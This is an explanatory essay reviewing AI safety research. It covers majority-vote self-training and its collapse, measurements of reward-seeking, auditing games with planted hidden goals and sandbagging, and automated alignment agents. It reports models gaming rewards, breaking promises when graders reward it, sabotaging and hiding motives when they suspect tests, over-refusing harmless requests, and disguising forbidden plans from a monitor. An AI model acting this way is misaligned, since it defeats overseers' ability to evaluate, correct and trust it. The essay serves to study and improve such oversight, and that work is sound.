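1. Take a batch of questions and have the current model answer each one many times (32 times in most of their experiments).
2. For each question, treat the most common final answer as correct.
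3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Adjust the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the model answers 15 in 50% of attempts, 12 in 40%, and something else in the remaining 10%. Out of 32 attempts, about 16 will typically answer 15 and about 13 will answer 12, so 15 wins the vote and the attempts that answered 12 get no reward. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5. After one round, the model answers 15 in 60% of attempts and 12 in 32%. After five rounds, it answers 15 in 88% and 12 in 9%, and after ten, 15 in 98% and 12 in 1%. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 0.98, even though the model has nearly stopped giving the correct answer.

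If the model had started with 12 at 50% and 15 at 40%, the same ten rounds would have raised its accuracy from 50% to 98%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In practice, the outcome also depends on luck in the early rounds. With 32 attempts, 12 would win the first vote in the original example about a quarter of the time.

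This is why such loops work best when the model is already mostly right. Suppose the correct answer is the model's most common one on 70 of 100 questions, and that it appears in 60% of attempts on those 70 and 20% of attempts on the other 30. The model's accuracy is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%. But if the correct answer is the most common one on only 30 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 32% to 30%. With these percentages, training raises accuracy only if the most common answer is correct on more than a third of the questions.

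On this view, the model learns to give in a single attempt the answer it would previously have reached by majority vote, which *SeRL* (2025) states as one of the aims of its method. The model gains no new knowledge this way. In practice the gains may go further, because an approach the model learns on one question can change the majority answer on another.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on three collections of problems. They tested it on other contest problems with known answers, so the measured gains did not depend on an AI judge. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. On MATH and past AIME contest problems, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the level that training on correct answers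 achieved.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing gradual gains. The same happened on MATH when training went through the problems more than twice. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximized its reward, since 32 identical answers always agree.

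Some of the early gains may have little to do with the quality of the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites evidence that models can improve even when the rewards are spurious, or because test questions had leaked into their training data. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. A rising test score therefore does not prove that the model's votes were mostly right.

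Later experiments on other models found the same early success and later failure. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes long training runs on several small models, with either majority votes or the model's own confidence as the reward. Training stayed stable only for a mathematics model trained on mathematics with majority votes. When the same model's reward was its confidence, training collapsed after about 200 steps. A general model trained on science questions collapsed with either reward.

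Accuracy in such a loop can also level off. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest without showing it the answers. It soon gave the same answer to a problem nearly every time, and its accuracy stopped rising but did not fall. Once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model has nothing left to learn from. With thousands of fresh problems, the attempts always disagree on some, and training keeps pushing the model towards agreement until the easiest solution is to give every problem the same answer.

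### What kept the loops stable

| Addition | Use of correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the right moment | For 1% of the DAPO problems | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Labels from votes by the original, frozen model | None | Stable, with results similar to the ordinary loop's |
| Training on the easiest third of DAPO | None, if votes decide which problems are easy | No collapse in three passes, and accuracy comparable to training on the correct answers to all of DAPO |
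| Votes on a rephrased version of each question | None | More stable than ordinary majority voting |
| Votes by a copy that changes more slowly | None | More stable than ordinary majority voting |

The first three results come from Shafayat and colleagues and the last two from *Co-rewarding* (2025). In one example from *Co-rewarding*, a model trained by ordinary majority voting reasoned correctly but then wrote "0" as its final answer, because its other attempts would give that answer. When votes on a rephrased question supply the label for the original, the model's answer to the original has to match its majority answer to the rephrased version. Just adding the rephrased questions to the training data worked less well.

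Frozen labels prevent collapse because different questions have different labels, so a model that always answers "0" gets almost no reward. A frozen reward model gives less protection, as Gao and colleagues found, because it scores any text, and the model being trained can search for texts that the reward model overrates. Frozen labels can also be wrong. In the example above, the original model's vote would fix 15 as the label, and the model would learn that wrong answer just as thoroughly as before.

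The 1% of problems with known answers were an anchor in the full sense, because they could show that the model was wrong. There were only about 170, and they did not correct individual mistakes. The developers could tell from them when to stop training, which they could not tell from the reward because it was still rising. A developer in a field without answer keys would need people to supply such answers and keep them out of training.

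Executable checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, can provide the reward directly. Shafayat and colleagues mention a project in which a model invents programming problems and trains on its own solutions, which are checked by running them. They did not combine such checks with majority voting, and they leave adding labelled examples to the training for future work. Their experiments therefore support using fresh labels to decide when to stop training, but do not show how many labels a developer would need to keep a model improving indefinitely.

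### When the model learns what its grader wants

A collapse is easy to spot because anyone reading the answers can see that they are nonsense. But a model that reasons about its grader may give good answers as long as the grader rewards them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but behaves as intended only because it concludes that a grader would probably catch it.

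Scores can't distinguish such a model from an honest one when the grader and the developers want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, thousands in all. One set described a grader that preferred one programming style and users who preferred another, and the other set swapped these preferences. If the two copies write different code, each in the style its grader prefers, their beliefs about the grader are influencing their behavior. An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it.

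The method passed most of its own tests. Researchers trained models to please either the grader, the company's leadership or users, and checked whether the method could tell which. It succeeded for the first two, but on three of four tests it wrongly found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. This error could make a single model look more reward-seeking than it is, but it matters less when comparing stages of the same training run.

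The main experiment used four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and weaker or mixed on the other two.

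In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a task it could complete only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the difference came mostly from its keeping the promise more often when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested this model with a grader known to reward honesty would have seen good behaviour that depended on the grader.

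These were unfinished versions of one model, so the result may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the null result doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it counts against the idea that any such training produces reward-seeking.

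Researchers have begun to work out which kinds of training would. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapted the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it says that

change in a trait's average = covariance(trait, fitness) / average fitness

In training, reward takes the place of fitness. A trait spreads if outputs that show it tend to get more reward than others, even if nobody meant to reward the trait. Estimates from this version of the equation closely tracked the changes measured in real models.

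Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model gets 1,000 rounds of training spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in at most 100 rounds, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the toy mathematical model behind the hypothesis, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

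This hypothesis is awkward because developers normally vary the training tasks to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But doing what the user asked also works on every kind of task, so variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over honest work. The grader's mistakes can favour reward-seeking, because on tasks it grades wrongly, a model that aims to satisfy the grader scores higher than one that does the job properly.

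## Do planted faults show that an evaluator can find real ones?

Planted faults can prove that an evaluator misses things, but finding them is weaker evidence that it would find a fault nobody planted. Researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. Højmark and colleagues ran a small test of this kind before studying o3. In larger tests, automated auditors have missed many planted faults, and their success has depended heavily on how the researchers planted them. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, so the auditor may never see the fault.

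### A model with a secret

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden goal (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model acquired this goal. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

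The biases left out of the second stage help show whether such a model has learned a goal or only a list of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and held back five biases. Training on the others made the model exploit those five more often, although its training data had only described them.

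Three of the four teams discovered the hidden goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes had relied on access to the model's training data, which contained the documents about the invented study. An outside auditor who can only chat with a model can't search its training data.

The game avoids circular validation between evaluator and system because people chose the right answer in advance and kept it from the auditors. This made it possible for a team to fail, as one did. Levine and Garwin's pulses of known energy gave them the same advantage, but Collins's objection about surrogate signals applies to both tests.

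### How much do automated auditors find?

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure their success rate. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Anthropic had used the same game to develop this agent, so the result may overstate how well it would do elsewhere. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

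AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and another language model decided whether any were right.

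The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write the openings of many texts for the target to continue. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 59% with a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained the add-on on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours.

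Newer agents still usually lose the 2025 game. The technology site Noqta reports that agents identified the hidden motive 12–15% of the time with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' new tool, and less than 3% of the time without it. To win, an agent had to explain why the model had its odd habits, which is harder than naming one of them. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind their tool supplies. The change may be fair, but it makes these results hard to compare with Anthropic's earlier 13%.

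These tests are still partly circular. For AuditBench, one Claude model acted out the behaviours to produce training conversations, another investigated, and a language model graded the guesses. But the grader compared each guess with the researchers' description of the behaviour, so it did not have to decide for itself what was wrong with the model.

Every model in AuditBench also has a planted fault, so its success rates do not show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human auditors five models. Two hid their real abilities by underperforming on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and three were harmless decoys, some with odd behaviors. The auditors classified one model correctly at first and two once they were allowed to train the models, fewer than the three they would have classified correctly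 by calling every model harmless.

Auditors did better against saboteurs that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and, as with LIGO's blind injections, the auditor did not know which ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher who read some of the most suspicious ones classified all five models correctly within two hours.

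The agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results.

### Would a real fault look the same?

Medical laboratories face the same problem when they test their instruments with control samples. Suppliers often make these controls by pooling patients' samples, adding substances to them, or freeze-drying them so that they keep. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* warns that this processing can change how an instrument responds. A control that avoids this problem is called commutable. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) explains that this means the same amount of a substance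 must produce the same response in the control as in a routine sample.

*Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* reports a test of controls for five bedside glucose meters. Researchers measured patients' samples on each meter and on a laboratory analyser, then fitted a line to show how the two readings normally correspond. They counted a control as commutable if its readings fell within the range expected for 95% of patients' samples. The three commercial controls were commutable on three, two and four of the five meters, while samples the researchers prepared from human whole blood were commutable on all five.

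Suppose a glucose meter reads patients' blood correctly but reads 12 on a control solution that contains 10 units. If the hospital lowers every reading by a sixth to correct the error, the meter will pass its test on the control, but every patient's reading will be a sixth too low.

A planted fault in an audit is like a control material in a medical laboratory, and a natural fault is like a patient's sample. Linsinger and colleagues stress that a control is commutable, meaning it behaves like patient samples, only for particular pairs of measurement methods. A planted fault may therefore be a fair test of an auditor that only chats with a model but too easy for one that examines the model's internal activity.

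There is good evidence that planting leaves traces inside a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity with the original model's on the first few words of random web pages, and the difference often revealed the subject. An agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces but sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well.

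Planting a fault can also leave clues in what a model writes. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data did. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. A similar bias that arose naturally might not leave this clue.

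Shenoy and colleagues found that the model described a planted behaviour in 22–26% of responses when they planted it after training their add-on, but in only 8–10% when the behaviour was already in the model before that training. They tested only two behaviours, both planted, but a natural fault would also often be present before the add-on was trained.

If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, an estimate of how many faults remain could be much too low. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of planted faults and six natural ones. If natural faults are equally easy to find, the model has about 6/0.6 = 10 of them, and the auditor has missed four. If the auditor is only two-fifths as likely to find a natural fault as a planted one, the six are 24% of the total, so the model has about 6/0.24 = 25 natural faults and the auditor has missed 19.

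Tests with planted faults can also underestimate an auditor. The people who made Taylor and colleagues' models were trying to fool the auditors, and an accidental fault may be easier to find. But researchers can plant only the faults they think of. A developer who wrongly believes that old window glass has sagged would never plant that belief as an error, so an auditor could find every planted fault and still share the developer's mistake.

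### When the model notices the test

A control sample can mislead because the instrument responds to it differently. In an AI audit, the model may also respond differently to the auditor because it recognises that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs was ordered to release another AI model without authorisation. It refused, reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for sabotage later. Its written reasoning revealed this motive, but a model may not write such reasoning down.

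Evaluation awareness has affected several recent system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it recognised the scenarios as tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. It described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and said that this model did not always voice its awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model voiced awareness so often.

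Counting such statements misses awareness that a model does not put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model to translate its internal activity. One copy, V, receives a list of numbers h that records the activity at one point in a text, and describes it in words. The other, R, tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training reduces the average of

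|h − R(V(h))|²

The researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code, which can happen when models train on each other. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made R only slightly less accurate, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information. But the descriptions often contained false details, so the researchers relied more on themes that recurred at several points.

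They then applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted it as showing awareness of being tested if an AI grader found a reference to testing in any of them. The grader agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 descriptions. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

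These percentages depend on the number of points sampled. If the grader gave a false positive at one point in 1,000, checking 50 points per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

Nobody can directly observe a model's belief that it is being tested, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower that belief. Rewriting tests to resemble real requests reduced measured awareness or left it unchanged on all 11 tests. The method can show which of two tests a model finds more suspicious, but not how strongly it believes that either is a test.

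Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model is aware of being tested. They measure how the model's internal activity changes when a prompt mentions a test, then subtract that change while the model works. During the Opus 4.6 audit, this reduced both voiced and unvoiced awareness on the three tests where either was common. Hua and colleagues tried suppression on a model built to study evaluation awareness. It made the model behave during tests more as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt still contained a clue that this was a test.

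Suppression may also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the activity researchers subtract may overlap with the activity that makes a model refuse. If the model then does something dangerous, the cause may be weakened refusal or that it no longer suspects a test. Researchers could check by subtracting the same activity during ordinary use, where the model rarely suspects a test. A large change in behaviour there would point to a direct effect on refusal.

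### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults can be more informative if they are planted by several methods. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of planting and concealment and 22.2% for the hardest. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours planted with documents, but on the hardest models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested the tool only on the easier models would have trusted it far too much. AuditBench's variety is still limited, because its main results all come from versions of one original model, each given narrow extra training.

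Faults that arise by accident during training don't have the artificial traces that planting a fault can leave. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka, and it still did so when "champagne" replaced "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

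The training data independently confirmed the explanation the AI tool had suggested, so the case is similar to a patient's sample with a confirmed diagnosis. But anyone could see that the replies were in the wrong language, so the case tested whether the tool could help explain a known fault, not find a hidden one.

Auditors can also compare their findings with problems that appear later. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic had previously rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In its system card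 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised that rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

These models mistook reality for a test, so more realistic tests alone would not have revealed the problem. An auditor would also have had to check what the models did when they wrongly believed their actions had no real consequences.

Known natural faults are also a biased sample. Those that auditors discover are probably easier to find than average, while those that emerge after an audit include the ones the auditors missed. Developers could reduce this bias by keeping every audit report unchanged and recording which later problems the auditors had already identified in it. As the record grew, developers could test whether the auditors who find the most planted faults also find the most natural ones.

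## What do today's automated alignment pipelines rest on?

Today's automated alignment pipelines rest on a few answer keys and benchmarks that people chose in advance, and on many more judgments by AI models, which often come from a single developer. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents proposed ways to train other models, ran the experiments and built on the results. Anthropic also relies on Claude models when it assesses a new Claude model for release. At each step, we can ask who graded the work and what could have shown that the grade was wrong.

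### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

Anthropic asked whether language models could help to align themselves in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its announcement of a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The study used a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and makes many mistakes, and the task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it ends up better than its teacher. In the study, the strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, and both had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

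The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on correct labels. A score of 0.23 then means about 65% accuracy, and 0.97 means just over 79%.

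Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked in parallel from different starting directions and shared their findings and code.

This pipeline scored predictions against correct labels, without relying on Claude's judgment. The researchers removed the labels from the agents' workspaces, and a separate server did the scoring. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each score gave them information about the test. Wen and colleagues concede that their test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning one used to choose between methods. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

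Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied the best method to checking mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust its settings but not its design. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Another of the agents' methods worked for mathematics but failed for code.

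The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 on the small models and was not the winning one, although The Decoder describes it that way.

That method resembles Dawid and Skene's way of estimating judges' error rates without an answer key. For each pair of replies, A and B, it combines the weak teacher's label with the strong model's own preference before training:

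odds that A is better = odds from the strong model's preference × P(teacher's label if A is better) / P(teacher's label if B is better)

Suppose the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on similar examples. If the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, the method raises A to 61% and chooses it over B. If the strong model is undecided, the method gives A 40% and repeats the teacher's choice. In the production test, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

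Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only one simple format. Although a single failed transfer doesn't rule out automated research at production scale, it shows that a good score on small models can depend on a feature that may be missing elsewhere, in this case a strong model with useful preferences.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Claude agents working to mitigate ten kinds of misbehaviour. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

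Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, described a training method and submitted the code for it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. An evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five sets of test questions, and all five agents could see the result.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed:

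(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a combined score of about 43%, and making no progress on any one of them gives a score of zero. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

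| Step | Who or what did it | What could have contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing failures and benchmarks | The researchers, who inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses per benchmark | Nothing later in the pipeline |
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The agents' experiments |
| Proposing training methods | Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark scores |
| Approving the code | Claude Opus 4.8 | A later search for cheating, also by Claude |
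| Scoring the trained models | Fixed rules on some benchmarks, AI judges on others | A benchmark that the agents never saw |
| Testing the chosen method in conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Benchmark scores, in part |
| Searching for cheating | Claude Sonnet 5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | A person reading the same records |

Claude models did the work in at least five of these seven steps, but the researchers separated some of the steps. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked them from opening the held-out benchmark files. The researchers also forbade them to use training data written by Claude or any larger model, so most methods relied on templates, public datasets and the small model's own answers. If the monitor enforced this rule, the rule should have prevented preference leakage, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's writing.

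Chen and colleagues consider this research comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is only partly true, because on some benchmarks a language model grades the answers. Where the original judge was too slow, the researchers could substitute a stronger one after checking that it reproduced the original's grades, but such a judge will also reproduce many of the original's mistakes.

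On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the held-out benchmark, but some of these benchmarks were more independent than others. The hallucination test used a separate dataset. The power-seeking test used other games from a benchmark that the agents were already trying to improve on, and the privacy test used another regulation from one such benchmark. Any systematic mistake in those two benchmarks' labels could therefore affect both the training score and the held-out score.

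An additional experiment shows that a held-out test can mislead even when it is a separate dataset. A team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on InjecAgent, which the main study had held out. But it closed only 2.0% of the gap on another benchmark, and on yet another it made the model worse by 11.9% of the gap. Anyone who had looked only at InjecAgent would have concluded that this narrow fix worked in general.

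The researchers also checked whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but the full report shows that the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected a method only if the new model's confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with a few hundred questions per test. A computer program scored the instruction-following test without any AI judge, so the test was a good anchor, but the rule for interpreting it was too lenient to detect moderate damage.

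Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But people still chose what to measure, and none of the study's scores could have revealed a bad choice.

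### How Petri works

After choosing a method for each failure, the researchers tested it with Petri, an open-source tool that examines a model through conversation. An audit has four steps:

1. A person writes an instruction, called a seed, that describes the behaviour to look for.
2. An AI model called the auditor invents a scenario and talks to the target model, for instance by playing a user with a harmful request.
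3. The target replies, and the conversation continues for a set number of turns.
4. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it against written criteria.

In this study, the judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For harmful requests, a clear refusal earned a 1, and concrete, usable help earned an 8 or more.

Petri can test situations that no fixed benchmark contains, but its results depend heavily on the auditor and the judge. Here, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both. The target models came from other developers, so Claude wasn't grading its own writing. But Claude had also designed the training, so if Claude models tend to overlook some subtle kind of deception, the agents are unlikely to train against it, the auditor is unlikely to provoke it, and the judge is unlikely to mark it down.

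The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The researchers also applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large and got similar results. They had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which method to test, but had not used Petri to choose anything, so Petri was the cleaner test in the main experiments.

The audit sometimes showed much less improvement than the benchmarks did. For deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. But when the method chosen for the audit was tested in three-turn conversations, it lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way to the safest score of 1. The two measures agreed better for prompt injection, where the benchmarks showed 79% of the gap closed and the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1.

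The same comparison suggests that the last part of the agents' search achieved little. A deception method from the middle of the ranking had a Petri score of 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, though the difference was within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, that small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may have continued too slowly to detect. The result would also fit the plateau that Gao and colleagues saw before further optimisation made results worse, but four methods tested on each of two failures are too few to settle this.

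### When agents optimise the Petri score

Petri loses much of its independence once agents start to optimise its score. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind, each lasting a week, on larger open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents tried to improve ten aspects of safety at once, and Petri held 548 conversations with each model version they submitted.

The researchers expected the agents to find easy ways to look safe, so they added further checks. For example, the AI judge would find nothing unsafe in nonsense, so a simple program checked for replies that were shorter than three words or kept repeating the same words. This program worked without an AI judge and could reject a version that the judge had rated perfectly safe.

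Refusing harmless requests was a more tempting shortcut. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 out of 100 on a combined scale but refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original model. The best version to pass every check scored only 21.6. Of the 73 versions that the checks rejected, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal. Without that check, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress and produced a less useful model. But the Petri judge also decided which refusals were excessive, so the judge's errors would affect this check too.

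In the most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data that would make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. This early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was a slightly weaker model by one general measure of capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, reached 72%.

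The closeness of these two numbers is hard to interpret. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this score, and the 65% comes from its best attempt. The released model was also trained for many other purposes, some of which the ten-part audit did not measure. Petri was a held-out test for the smaller models, but it could not be one in this experiment because it was the target. Chen and colleagues also don't name the model that judged these conversations. If it was a Claude model, the same model family wrote the training data, learned from it and graded the result.

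A fairer comparison would run both versions on tests that Sonnet 5 had never optimised against and have people grade a random sample of the conversations. If the 65% version still scored close to the released one, the case for this kind of training would be much stronger.

Anthropic lists several things the research did not measure. The ten failures exclude some that matter in real products, such as political bias, and others so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them. The checks on other abilities covered only a few chosen in advance. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious omission because a developer would usually want to train a model further.

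### Who monitors the automated researchers?

Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 attempts by the agents for signs of cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in pieces, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39 methods, an agent reran the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code (some cases overlapped). Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became one of the study's reported methods.

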